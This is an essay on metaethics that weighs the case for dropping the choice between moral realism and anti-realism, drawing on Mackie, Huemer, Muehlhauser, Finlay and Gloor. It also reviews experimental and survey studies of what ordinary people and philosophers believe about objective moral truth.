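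Kahane (2013), in *Must metaethical realism make a semantic claim?*, argues that we should take seriously the possibility that expressivists are right about our evaluative talk even though objective values exist. Mackie had shown that the realist's claim about meaning is not sufficient for realism, and Kahane adds that it is not necessary either. If so, Ayer could be right about language without giving anyone a reason to reject Enoch's metaphysics. An anti-realist would have to attack the metaphysics directly, as Mackie does with his second premise.

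Religion offers a similar case. *The Value Question in Metaphysics* contrasts theists who believe in a supernatural creator with "irrealist" theists, who also say that God exists but use the words to express religious attitudes. Even if everyone in a congregation were an irrealist theist, there could still be a creator, though nothing said in their services would refer to it.

Mackie allowed for something like this. He insisted that whether values are objective is a separate question from whether moral statements describe anything, and that neither answer entails the other. Berker notes that, for Mackie, the theory that moral statements merely report the speaker's feelings rules out objective values only among the values we are aware of.

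Mackie also answered Hare's challenge about the two worlds. He replied that in the world with objective values there is "something that backs up and validates some of the subjective concern". People there could also come to care about something by finding out that it was worth caring about. The first difference remains on the island, but the islanders seem to have lost the means of finding out what is worth caring about.

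### Whether anyone could think about such values

When an islander says, "Perhaps there are objective values after all", she uses "values" in the only way she knows, so she seems to be expressing an attitude rather than raising a possibility. We can describe what she is missing only if our own value words do more than express attitudes. If expressivists are right about *our* language, we are in her position, and the story of the island doesn't describe anything.

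Kahane denies that the possibility is incoherent or ineffable, and holds that realists seem committed to saying it makes sense. That commitment is hard for them to escape, because if values don't depend on what anyone thinks or says, they can hardly depend on someone having a word for them. But this doesn't yet explain how the islander could have the thought.

She could have it indirectly, by wondering whether anything has the property her ancestors meant by "wrong". Someone who knows no physics can wonder in the same way whether electrons have the property that physicists call spin. Even people without such ancestors could suppose that there are facts for which they have no concepts, since everyone once lacked the concept of spin. So the possibility can be expressed, but these thoughts have very little content. If Parfit is right that we can't define a reason in other terms, the islanders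 couldn't construct the concept from the ones they have, so they could wonder whether there were such facts but not what they were required to do.

We may be better placed, because philosophers such as Parfit have deliberately tried to introduce the concept of an irreducible reason. If his examples succeed in introducing it, it doesn't matter whether ordinary speakers already had the concept, which is partly a question for surveys.

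A realist who accepted that our talk is like the islanders' would have a weaker case, since she could no longer argue from what people seem to claim when they disagree about eating meat. She might still use Enoch's argument from deliberation, which starts from choosing rather than from the meanings of words. But the islanders choose careers without thinking of irreducible truths, and they look very much like the people in Lenman's reply to Enoch who merely schmeliberate.

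### Counting the positions again

In the count of 34 positions, question 2 was whether any of *our* positive normative claims are true. If our claims can't be true, the answer has to be "no", so the count left out the reverse case. If question 2 is instead whether there are any normative truths, whether or not our claims state them, a "no" to question 1 doesn't settle the answer. If the answer is "yes", then whatever the answer to question 1, questions 3 to 7 arise about those truths, with their 32 patterns of answers.

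| Are our claims truth-apt? | Are there normative truths, ours or not? | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32 |
| No | Yes | 32 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |

The total is 66. Many of the 32 new positions are hard to take seriously. Half of them answer "no" to question 3, which makes them versions of relaxed realism for people whose talk states no normative truths. Scanlon thinks we establish such truths by the standards of the normative domain, and it is unclear what those standards could be if nobody made normative claims.

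The first row also contains two different views. One is that some of our normative claims are true. The other is that we try to state normative truths and always fail, although there are some that nobody has stated, as Miller allows. Counting these views separately would add another 32 positions and bring the total to 98.

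## The case for dropping the choice between realism and anti-realism

With 66 or 98 possible positions, sorting people into two groups looks crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for combinations such as "non-skeptical, relativistic, non-naturalistic moral anti-realism". Several writers have concluded, for different reasons, that asking whether someone is a realist is a poor way to find out what she thinks. Michael Huemer thinks the usual division separates people who agree about the most important issue. Luke Muehlhauser thinks the dispute combines several good questions, each with its own answer. Finlay blames the vocabulary philosophers use to state the dispute.

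### Huemer's dividing line

Huemer defends intuitionism, a form of robust realism on which we know some evaluative truths by intuition. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) he starts with the usual classification, on which a realist thinks that "good" purports to refer to a property, that some things have this property, and that they have it independently of observers. Naturalists and intuitionists both count as realists on this classification. But Huemer thinks the deepest disagreement is about whether evaluative facts are fundamentally different in kind from all other facts. Those he calls dualists think they are. Monists think that all facts are fundamentally non-evaluative, so they must either explain value in other terms or deny that there are value facts.

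| View | Usual classification | Huemer's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitionism | Realist | Dualist |
| Naturalism | Realist | Monist, explains value in other terms |
| Subjectivism | Anti-realist | Monist, explains value in other terms |
| Non-cognitivism | Anti-realist | Monist, denies value facts |
| Error theory | Anti-realist | Monist, denies value facts |

This draws the line at irreducibility instead of attitude-independence. The best reason for doing so is that some philosophers on opposite sides of the usual line disagree about very little. Railton and Smith, for example, disagree about whether a person's idealised wants make a claim true or only indicate what does, but they could agree on every fact about Lonnie's body and desires. Enoch believes in a further fact that neither of them accepts. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Huemer's picture "wholly right"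 and notes that it puts even Cornell realism with the monists.

The same reviewer asks whether the classification is exhaustive. Relaxed realists are hard to place on it because they accept irreducible truths without metaphysical backing. Parfit also pointed out that a person could think our reasons depend entirely on our desires, yet hold that the fact that we have those reasons is irreducible. This person falls on Enoch's side of Huemer's line, although she would agree with Street that someone who cares about nothing has no reasons.

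Which line is deeper depends on what we want to know. Huemer's is better for listing what exists, but the usual one is better for asking whether a whole society could be wrong about slavery even though everyone in it approved, because Boyd can say that it could and the crudest subjectivist can't. Huemer also has a practical reason for his choice, since he claims in *Ethical Intuitionism* that "anti-realism really boils down to the view that nothing matters" (quoted in the review *Huemer's Clarkeanism*). According to the review, he admits that most anti-realists would deny this. Street, for example, thinks that plenty of things matter, because people value them. In any case, Huemer's proposal replaces one two-way division with another, so it is a weak argument for giving up two-way divisions.

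### Several questions under one word

Muehlhauser's argument in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011) would do more to undermine the choice between realism and anti-realism. He begins with the puzzle of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if "sound" means an experience of hearing. Once we say which we mean, there is nothing left to argue about, and nobody needs to find out which meaning is correct. Some definitions still fail because they refer to nothing, as would happen if "sound" meant fairies carrying messages through the ether.

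Muehlhauser treats moral words in the same way. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist, uses "better" to mean that something tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The evidence suggests that a northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism in this sense. If Railton asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, he means the one that a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of, and Muehlhauser thinks the evidence suggests that it isn't. The theologian William Lane Craig uses "ought" to mean what a just and loving God approves of. Muehlhauser, an atheist, thinks this definition fails for the same reason as the fairy example, because no such God exists.

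He finds the same ambiguity in "objective". Harris's facts about well-being don't depend on anyone's opinions, but they do depend on there being minds. Craig's facts don't depend on human opinions, but they do depend on God's. Independence from human opinions is also a weak requirement, since a morality based on the preferences of Washoe the chimpanzee would meet it. So two people who both say that morality is objective may hold views with little in common.

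Muehlhauser concludes that his view is realist in one sense, because there are moral facts on several definitions of "moral" and we can investigate them. It is anti-realist in another sense, because none of these definitions gives us the one true theory of morality and because the view may not allow for rules that bind everyone. He doesn't think it matters which label we use.

Gloor, who holds a similar view, compares ethics to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Claims about the duck can be true or false, such as the true claim that its beak is slightly open, but there is no point in asking whether the drawing is *really* of a duck. Gloor noticed something similar when he worked in animal advocacy, where arguments that persuaded some people seemed irrelevant to others. If morality is about making the world better for every creature that matters, we ought not to buy factory-farmed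 meat, but if it is about the rules people would agree on in order to live together, we may have no obligations to animals. Gloor used to think that one side must have misunderstood what morality is, but he now thinks the two sides may have been answering different questions.

In *Metaethical pluralism* (2011), Richard Joyce applies a similar idea to metaethics itself, suggesting that naturalism and moral scepticism may both be permissible. This develops Lewis's thought that choosing between speaking strictly and speaking loosely about value is mainly a matter of temperament. An enlightened naturalist, in Joyce's sense, admits that her way of making the concept of morality more precise was optional. She can therefore adopt the sceptic's way of speaking when she wants to see what she can learn from it, and the sceptic can adopt hers.

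### Whether people would still disagree

The obvious difficulty for pluralism is disagreement, which van Gorkum discusses in *Meta-Ethical Pluralism and Disagreement*. If you and I mean different things by "wrong", we are talking past each other when you say abortion is wrong and I say it isn't. One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that people often change their minds in such discussions without changing their definitions, and often without having any clear definition.

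Another reader gave the fairly good answer that if people's values overlap without being the same, we should expect moral arguments to work on some people and fail on others, as they do. For example, opponents of abortion often argue that an embryo is a human organism distinct from its mother. This may persuade someone who already values all human organisms and hadn't thought about the biology, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only sentient creatures matter or who puts control over one's own body first. This answer explains why people are persuaded, but it leaves open whether those who aren't persuaded still disagree. The better reply, as with Moral Twin Earth, is that people who have to settle on one law or course of action disagree about what to do, whatever their words mean.

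A more serious problem is that most people who ask what is right haven't chosen a definition. Muehlhauser distinguishes an "austere" metaethicist, who answers only after the questioner has defined her terms, from an "empathic" one, who helps her find out what she meant. He suspects that no definition a person stipulates matches what she had in mind. If he is right, the austere method never answers quite the question she meant to ask, and we have to rely mostly on the empathic method. Muehlhauser planned to explain that method in later posts but never wrote them. He added only a summary of some initial thoughts, which appeared in 2017 as the last part of *No-Nonsense Metaethics*.

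The austere metaethicist can say that whether the man has a reason to take the pill depends on what "reason" means. He has no reason based on what he wants now, but he does have one based on what he will want next month. Parfit would say that he meant neither and was asking about an irreducible reason. Muehlhauser replies that an "ought" either refers in the end to the world of mathematics and physics or fails to refer to anything, and he admits that this assumes reductionism. So on Parfit's question, Muehlhauser agrees with the error theorist and is not a pluralist.

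### Finlay on the word "normativity"

In *Beyond Normativity*, Finlay (2024) compares metaethics to the wheel of rebirth in Hindu and Buddhist thought. Philosophers pick a word for a special feature that moral demands seem to have and the rules of chess lack. Then somebody points out that the word also has an everyday use without the special feature, and after some years of argument they move on to another word. Foot made the point about "ought" in 1972, Mackie about "good" in 1977 and Williams about "reason" in 1979. "Normative" became fashionable in the 1980s and 1990s partly as a way to avoid this ambiguity, but it turned out to be ambiguous in the same way.

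Finlay thinks the same is now happening to "fitting" and "matters". Amusement can be a fitting response to a witty joke even if the joke is offensive and it would be wrong to be amused. Keeping your queen matters if you want to win at chess, even if winning doesn't matter.

Finlay explains the pattern by dividing each judgement that guides our decisions into two parts. Suppose someone thinks, "I have to wear a mask." She thinks, roughly, that she must wear one if she is going to avoid infecting people, or perhaps avoid a fine. This is an ordinary fact about means and ends. The judgement guides her because she cares about not infecting people, or about the fine. A person who didn't care could state the same fact as coolly as we state what the mafia's code requires. According to Finlay, moral judgements seem special because we side with morality and not with the mafia.

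The main theories then go wrong by leaving out one of the parts or treating it as something else. Finlay compares them to flat maps of the globe, which can preserve the areas of countries or their shapes but not both. The theories also differ over *whose* concern makes a judgement normative. Everyone accepts that the man must take the pill if he is to avoid agony. When Parfit judges that the man ought to take it, an expressivist will call this judgement normative because Parfit cares about the agony. A subjectivist will deny that it is normative for the man, because the man doesn't care. Parfit will say it is normative whatever anybody cares about, but Finlay thinks Parfit has mistaken his own concern for a feature of the facts.

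If the man did care, and were deciding for himself, all three would call his judgement normative. Finlay thinks philosophers concentrate on cases like this, where the answers agree, and so assume they are discussing the same subject.

This is an attractive explanation of why the debates make no progress, but it isn't neutral. Finlay holds that nothing has the property that Parfit and Enoch believe in, and that there is "merely a confused idea" of it. He thinks that people project their concerns onto the world, much as someone dazzled by a laser may see a blur hovering in front of her. If he is right, Enoch is wrong, which would mean that one side had won the argument, not that there was nothing to argue about.

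The history of the vocabulary doesn't settle the matter either. If the concept of an irreducible reason is fundamental, attempts to express it in other words would keep failing, just as Finlay describes. He has a rival explanation of those failures, and its merits depend on how well it handles the hard cases. He says the hardest may be a person wondering what her final ends ought to be. She can't easily be asking what would serve the ends she already has. The man with the pill would be in this position if he asked whether he ought to care about next month.

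Finlay would rather people keep the word "normativity" and get used to asking each other which sense they mean. He thinks a replacement would soon become ambiguous in the same way, and that philosophers would forget what they had learned from this one.

### Views that would change how we live

Gloor proposes keeping the word "realism" but reserving it for views that would make a difference to people's lives if they were true. He has little interest in whether ordinary moral sentences state facts or express attitudes. He says that if he were discussing religion with philosophers who wanted to know whether scripture was written as parables, he would want to ask whether there is a God. By this standard, only two kinds of moral realism count as realism. One is the view that there are irreducible normative truths, which the section on robust realism discusses. The other is what Gloor calls One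 Compelling Axiology, where an axiology is a theory of what is good or bad.

Gloor starts from Railton's naturalism, which he finds too vague. Railton says that morality gives equal weight to everyone's interests, but there are many ways to decide what a person's interests are and who counts as "everyone". For instance, Railton doesn't say whether it is good to create new happy people or only to make existing people happier. One Compelling Axiology would answer all such questions, and no other answers would be equally defensible.

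Gloor tests whether there is such a theory by asking whether philosophically inclined people would converge on one under ideal conditions. They could reflect for as long as they liked, with the best possible library, the great moral philosophers brought back to life, and some way of preventing charismatic people from having too much influence. Gloor would call himself a realist if nearly all of them found the question clear enough to answer and arrived at much the same highly specific theory. He admits that there is no single correct account of ideal conditions, and says the test would also fail if different reasonable versions led to very different theories.

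Convergence like this would matter to anyone who wants to do good. She would have little reason to trust her present opinions over those of someone whose views seem bizarre to her, since the two would eventually agree and neither knows on what. But their agreement wouldn't show that the theory was true independently of attitudes. The reasoners might agree because they had all discovered something, or because they had similar brains and a common evolutionary history. Nearly everyone sees the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, and we explain this by how human vision works. We can check the lines with a ruler, but we have no comparable way to check values. The people Street imagines, who evolved more like social insects, might also converge, but on a theory that gave individuals much less weight.

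So it matters which reasoners have to agree. Agreement among humans may only reflect facts about human beings. Agreement among all possible coherent minds would be much stronger evidence, but it would also be much less likely, given Joyce's objection to Smith that people start with different desires. Even if Caligula accepted the theory as a correct account of what is good for others, he could ask why he should promote their good. Gloor allows for this, and is willing to call a theory of value realist even if it gives nobody any obligations.

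Finlay denies that there are objective normative facts, but he allows for the hope, which he attributes to both Hume and Kant, that everyone would side with morality under ideal conditions. So he could accept this convergence without becoming a realist. Conversely, a robust realist can think that even ideal reasoners would miss some of the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, facts that don't depend on our minds are the very ones we could all be wrong about.

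If the theory were true *because* ideal reasoners would accept it, its truth would depend on what people would believe under ideal conditions, so it would be attitude-dependent in the sense that matters here. Gloor doesn't say that their acceptance would make the theory true, since he thinks it would be circular to define morality as what such people would agree about. He claims only that their agreement would be relevant to how we live.

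Relevance can't settle who is a realist, though. Gloor concedes that some subjectivist and constructivist views would also affect how people live if true, but he classes them as anti-realist because he wants to reserve "realism" for the most consequential views. That is reasonable for his purposes, but someone who wanted to know what exists, or whether everybody could be mistaken, would classify the views differently.

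### What still divides people

A defender of the choice between realism and anti-realism can say that Muehlhauser has answered the question he meant to set aside. He believes in many sets of moral facts, but he thinks that no set is privileged and that none binds people regardless of what they want. He therefore answers "no" to two of the seven questions, those about uniqueness and authority, and many people would call that anti-realism.

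Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, explains why a lack of uniqueness might be enough to make a view anti-realist. Realists want there to be properties that determine what we should do. If there were a great many of them and they conflicted, we would seem no better off than if there were none. Clarke-Doane separates realism from uniqueness and would resist this step, and by Sayre-McCord's definition Muehlhauser is plainly a realist. So the charge of renaming depends on how much "realism" is taken to require. It wouldn't trouble Muehlhauser much, since he says his view is anti-realist in the more demanding sense. But he can't also claim that the dispute was only about labels, because Parfit thinks Muehlhauser's view leaves something out.

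In *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) describe how a person in a case like Sticky Situation, where morality and prudence conflict, may still ask what she "really and truly" should do. The austere metaethicist would ask her what she means by "should", but offering her more senses of the word won't help, because she wants to know which of them to live by.

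McPherson and Plunkett also distinguish describing the normative concepts people have from asking which ones they ought to use. Muehlhauser's advice to choose a definition and get on with the work belongs to the second project, which is itself defined using "ought". Finlay's own recommendations also raise the question of who ought to follow them, and he answers it consistently. He says they are addressed to people who want a shared understanding of metaethics and may have no force for anyone else. But this also implies that nothing he recommends binds people regardless of what they want.

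The question of whether anything binds us regardless of our attitudes therefore seems to survive all three complaints. It requires a clear enough distinction between what depends on attitudes and what doesn't. Gideon Rosen has attacked that distinction by arguing that, from an anthropologist's standpoint, even a society's inventions are there to be discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective* replies that someone could discover that pavlova was invented in Australia and not in New Zealand, but pavlova would still be an invention. Borderline cases don't abolish the distinction, because other cases are clear. For example, a diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth a thousand dollars only because people value it.

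Enoch, Scanlon and Parfit answer "yes" to the question about what binds us, while Street, Railton, Muehlhauser, Finlay and Streumer answer "no". Korsgaard and Blackburn are harder to place. Korsgaard thinks that morality binds us whatever we happen to want, but only because of what every agent must value, so her answer depends on whether "our attitudes" include the ones we can't avoid having. Blackburn says "yes" and means it as a moral judgement, so we need to ask him a further question, such as whether he believes in the weightier properties of question 3. The question therefore divides people less neatly than its defenders would like, but two hard cases are a minor drawback when nearly everyone else can answer it.

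Asking what binds us also doesn't restore the usual division between realists and anti-realists. Railton is a moral realist by most definitions, but on this question he agrees with Street and the error theorists. Most naturalists end up grouped with the subjectivists, as they did in Huemer's classification, but here the reason is that they give up authority, whereas Huemer's reason was that they deny a special kind of fact.

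## What ordinary speakers and philosophers believe about moral truth

Mackie's argument begins with the premise that people who call an act wrong mean that it is wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Many realists rely on a similar premise. They argue that because morality seems to ordinary people to consist of objective truths, we have some initial reason to think it does. For a long time the only evidence about what ordinary people believe was philosophers' impressions of how ordinary people talk. Psychologists have since run dozens of experiments, most of which ask people how they interpret a moral disagreement.

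### A disagreement about bank robbery

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave fifty Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, social convention, taste and fact. The students rated how much they agreed with each statement and said whether they considered it true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements on which the student had a firm view, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer, for example, that the other person was surely mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was.

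Students scored 3 for objectivism on a statement if they called it true or false and said the person who disagreed with them was mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and said neither person had to be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste.

Answers varied a lot between the ethical statements, which the average doesn't show. Sixty-one per cent of the students thought it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The students also tended to agree that abortion, assisted death and stem cell research were permissible in the cases described, but no more than 8 per cent called any one of those claims true. Only 13 of the 50 students treated all the ethical statements alike.

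In a second experiment, with 76 people, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there *can be a correct answer* as to whether each statement is true. Ethical statements now scored 2.60 and factual ones 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The answers again depended heavily on the topic. Eighty-three per cent thought there could be a correct answer about the bank robbery, but only 17 per cent thought so about assisted death.

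These results suggest that people are objectivists about some moral questions and not about others. But in the first experiment 86 per cent of the students also called a statement about driving on the left true, a higher share than for any ethical statement. Hardly anyone can believe that the rules of the road hold regardless of what people have decided, so "true" can't have meant "attitude-independently true" to all of these students.

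### What participants thought the question was

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants in such studies are not answering a metaethical question. Goodwin and Darley had asked people to explain why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded seven of 102 responses because the explanation showed a misunderstanding. Bush recoded 100 of the explanations. He judged that only 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views, while 44 per cent attributed it to something else and 15 per cent were unclear. One participant supposed the other person was thinking of a bank robbery in extreme circumstances, and someone who supposes this can say neither party is mistaken without being a relativist.

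Bush's coding is fairly strict. He counted the answer that the other person "has clearly misplaced his or her conscience" as unclear, though the person who gave it seems to have understood the question. But there is other evidence of misreading. James Beebe asked people about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45 per cent of his American participants answered that both sides could be correct. They can't have thought that Caesar both drank the wine and didn't, so they probably meant that either side might be right, since nobody can now find out.

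In *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective*, Beebe and his co-authors report that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to ethical statements in very similar patterns. But about half the participants in each country also answered that both sides could be right in a disagreement about Caesar, so the patterns may be similar partly because participants in all three countries misread the question in the same way.

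Asking people directly whether moral truth is "objective" doesn't help much in finding out what they believe. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what the phrase means. Bush thought that three had clearly given the intended meaning, and Moss thought that none had. Twenty-three gave a meaning closer to the opposite, for instance that moral truth is objective because everybody has a different view of it.

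The same problem arises in research on disagreement with distant cultures. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, report six studies in which people gave objectivist answers about disagreements within their own culture but increasingly relativist ones as the other party's way of life became stranger. The strangest were aliens who valued only making pentagonal shapes. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants assumed the aliens didn't fully understand the harmful act. When they varied the alien's capacity to understand it, among other changes to the design, they found high rates of objectivism. If I think someone doesn't understand what stabbing does to a person, my reluctance to call him mistaken about its wrongness shows very little about my metaethics.

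### Finer answer options

Most of these misreadings make people look less objectivist than they are. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, point out two flaws in the older studies that make people look more objectivist. The studies counted an answer as realist if it said that only one side in a disagreement was right. But a cultural relativist will also say this when both sides belong to the same culture, because a culture has only one dominant view. The studies also counted it as realist to call a moral claim true, though someone who does so may think that attitudes make it true.

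Pölzler and Wright therefore taught participants the difference between moral and metaethical claims, tested whether they had understood it, and gave them a separate option for each main theory. They surveyed 172 Americans, some recruited online and some from a college, and analysed 117 after removing people who had rushed, failed attention checks or copied their explanations from Wikipedia. Some tasks were about morality in general. In one, participants chose whether moral facts are most like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. Other tasks concerned particular sentences, such as "Martin Luther King was a righteous man", and each participant saw only the sentences they had classed as moral. When someone said that only one party to a disagreement was right, the researchers asked whether this would still be true if the parties belonged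 to different cultures, and then if God had given them different commands.

Anti-realist answers made up 77 per cent of the total on the general tasks and 89 per cent on the particular sentences.

| Answer fits | Morality in general | Particular sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Secular realism | 13% | 8% |
| Theist realism | 10% | 4% |
| Cultural relativism | 36% | 24% |
| Individual subjectivism | 25% | 42% |
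| Error theory | 4% | 9% |
| Non-cognitivism | 19% | 20% |

About three quarters of the answers on a separate task classed moral sentences as truth-apt. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the same-culture disagreements using the method of earlier studies, the share of realist answers rose from 13 to 35 per cent on the general task and from 11 to 40 per cent on the particular sentences. So much of the objectivism in those earlier studies probably came from the scoring method.

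If "attitude-independent" excludes dependence on God's attitudes as well as ours, the theist answers don't count as realist either, and the realist share is smaller. But there are reasons for caution about the headline figures. On the task that simply described the theories, 68 per cent of answers were anti-realist, but so were four of the six options, so random choices would have produced 67 per cent. The participants weren't choosing at random, since 30 per cent chose non-cognitivism and only 4 per cent the error theory. But they had trouble keeping to one theory. Non-cognitivism fell to 3 per cent when the task was to compare morality with science, religion, taste and so on, and only 18 of the 117 participants gave answers that fitted the same theory on all four general tasks.

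The choice and wording of the sentences also matter. Nobody gave a secular realist answer about racial discrimination, although 79 per cent of the people in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment had said there could be a correct answer about it. The newer sentence stated that discriminating is *not* wrong, which may have confused some people. None of the ten sentences was about murder or rape, and Pölzler and Wright accept that more extreme examples might have produced more realist answers.

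Realists also reply, more generally, that explicit opinions are the wrong evidence. Brink wrote that his appeal to common sense was not "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll", because he was interested in what moral practice presupposes. Pölzler and Wright answer that the first attempts to measure less reflective intuitions support the same conclusion as their own studies. Realists could also reasonably say that people who insist that slaveholders were mistaken are showing what they think about moral truth, however they answer a survey. But in the surveys described in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, most people did not believe in objective moral error, progress or knowledge, and they attributed little or no more objectivity to these in morality than in social convention or personal preference.

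### Answers as signals

People may also choose a metaethical answer for what it conveys about them. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025, *Signaling (in)tolerance*) propose that a relativist answer signals tolerance of disagreement and an objectivist one signals intolerance. They tested this in five studies. Participants rated relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, with better moral character, and as more desirable company, but rated objectivists as more morally serious. With concrete issues, the ratings also depended on whether there was agreement about the issue. When asked to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed with them, or someone who disagreed, people changed their answers accordingly.

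In the fifth study the researchers told participants that such a person would evaluate them, and this made no difference to their answers. Moss and colleagues suggest that either the participants didn't really worry about their reputations or reputation affects these answers less than the other studies had implied. So they have shown that people interpret relativism as tolerance, but not that this explains why people give relativist answers. It is still a plausible explanation for some of those answers. For example, a student who says that nobody has to be mistaken about abortion may only mean that she doesn't want to condemn anyone.

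### What philosophers think

Philosophers are less likely than ordinary speakers to misread the question. Nearly 1,800 of them answered David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Respondents could choose both, so at least 12 per cent chose neither. They could also answer that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

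A further question, put to only part of the sample, offered five theories, and people could again choose more than one. About 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent the error theory. Expressivism and the error theory add up to about 16 per cent, well under the 26 per cent who favoured anti-realism on the broader question, so some of the constructivists probably called themselves anti-realists there, as Street would.

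In the 2009 version of the survey, moral realists also tended to be realists about other subjects. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match, moral realism had a correlation of 0.41 with the view that aesthetic value is objective, 0.34 with belief in abstract objects such as numbers, and 0.32 with scientific realism. Perhaps people who find one argument for realism convincing apply it elsewhere, or perhaps some people are more comfortable with facts that don't depend on us. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

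The surveys in *Moral progress, knowledge and error* included philosophers and philosophy students, most of whom didn't believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error either. This is hard to reconcile with the 62 per cent who chose moral realism in the PhilPapers survey. The students may account for some of the difference. PhilPapers also left "moral realism" undefined, so somebody who thinks only that some moral claims are true could have chosen it.

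### One commitment, several or none

Michael Gill argued in 2009 that metaethicists had wrongly assumed that ordinary moral talk is uniform. He thinks that some of it commits people to objective truths and some doesn't, that some of it describes and some expresses attitudes, and that in places there may be no definite commitment to find. People may differ from one another in this respect, and one person may also vary from topic to topic. The experiments fit this quite well, at least if we take the answers at face value. If Gill is right, Mackie's first premise is true of some moral claims and false of others, so even a sound version of his argument would show only that *some* moral talk is in error. (Muehlhauser's pluralism is different, because he thinks that people are all describing something but have different definitions.)

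Don Loeb suspects that at least some people use moral words in a way that commits them both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none, as Sayre-McCord explains in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*. In that case "wrong" might be like "round square", and nothing could be wrong because the concept is incoherent. Or the word might express no concept at all. Loeb calls his view moral incoherentism, and thinks it would support anti-realism because people who use moral words would not be talking about anything.

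The evidence for incoherence is weaker than the evidence for variation. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer about bank robbery but not about abortion isn't contradicting herself, just as someone can consistently think that a clear question has an answer and a vague one doesn't. The participants who favoured different theories on different tasks are better evidence for Loeb's view. But they may have had no settled opinion about metaethics, and a person can use a word coherently without having a coherent theory of it, as most people use "the" without being able to explain well what it means.

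In *Moral Judgment and the Content-Attitude Distinction*, Uriah Kriegel argues that some moral judgements are beliefs and others are not. He is writing about moral thought rather than talk, and he counts any mental state that evaluates something morally as a moral judgement. He compares believing that flying is dangerous with being afraid of flying. Both states evaluate flying as dangerous, but danger is part of what the belief is about, whereas a frightened animal may have no concept of danger. Similarly, a man can believe that it was wrong to lie to Smith, or he can feel guilty about lying to Smith. The belief is true or false, but the guilt can only be fitting or unfitting, because in feeling guilty he isn't thinking *that* anything is the case.

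A person can also have the moral belief without the emotion. Someone too exhausted to feel indignant about a massacre any longer may still believe that it was unjust. Kriegel's view seems right, but it is less of a compromise than it looks. Railton and Enoch can agree that guilt isn't a belief. The old dispute was about the state of mind of people who sincerely say that lying is wrong, and Kriegel sides with those who say it is a belief with moral content. Blackburn would reply that this so-called belief is itself an attitude. Kriegel's view does help error theorists, however. If nothing is unjust, the belief that the massacre was unjust is false, but the indignation isn't, so a person could stay indignant without making that mistake.

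### God, love and mystery

Sayre-McCord doubts that discoveries about how ordinary people use moral words could settle much. Suppose you wonder whether God exists, and someone argues that he does because God is love and mystery, and both plainly exist. You object that this changes the subject. If they then produced careful research showing that most people now mean "there is love and mystery" when they say that God exists, you would have to find other words for your doubt, but you would have no more reason than before to believe in an all-powerful creator.

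In the same way, if most people turned out to use "wrong" for whatever their society punishes, that would not answer someone who wondered whether anything is wrong regardless of what societies punish. This agrees with Kahane's claim that the existence of values doesn't depend on what our words mean. Sayre-McCord thinks theories of moral language should describe only people genuinely engaged in moral thought, not everyone who uses moral words.

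The danger is that a philosopher could protect any theory by deciding that the people who don't fit it aren't engaged in moral thought. Sayre-McCord answers that rival theorists largely agree on the central cases. He also concedes that the more unusual your question is, the more reason you have to suspect that it is confused, because nobody learns to think about morality on their own. He accepts, too, that the evidence might support some version of incoherentism. So his reply lets us still ask whether there are objective values, but it doesn't save the argument that there probably are because everybody thinks so. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) similarly concludes that the findings challenge arguments for moral realism.

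Survey results that seem to support anti-realism also weaken the best-known argument for the error theory, Mackie's, because its first premise is a claim about what people mean by moral statements.

### Which questions the data reach

The experiments bear most directly on the first of the seven questions, whether normative claims are truth-apt. Even on that question, they record only people's opinions about their own words. A quasi-realist would also agree that moral sentences are true or false.

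For that reason the data provide little evidence on question 3, about weightier properties. In a pilot study, Pölzler and Wright tried to test whether people think of moral truth as matching the facts, as coherence, or as only a way of repeating a moral commitment. The participants' explanations showed that they had seriously misunderstood what the researchers were asking. Question 5, about irreducibility, is no easier to test, and the main study grouped naturalists and non-naturalists under the same answer.

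On question 4, the experiments can show whether people *believe* that moral truths are attitude-independent, but not whether any are. They bear on question 7 only indirectly, because someone can believe that morality varies between cultures without believing that there are rival sets of moral facts, none of them privileged. *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure* gives some support for keeping such beliefs apart. Its statistical analysis of people's answers to twenty statements found that the tendencies to see moral truth as independent, as universal and as divine were separate.

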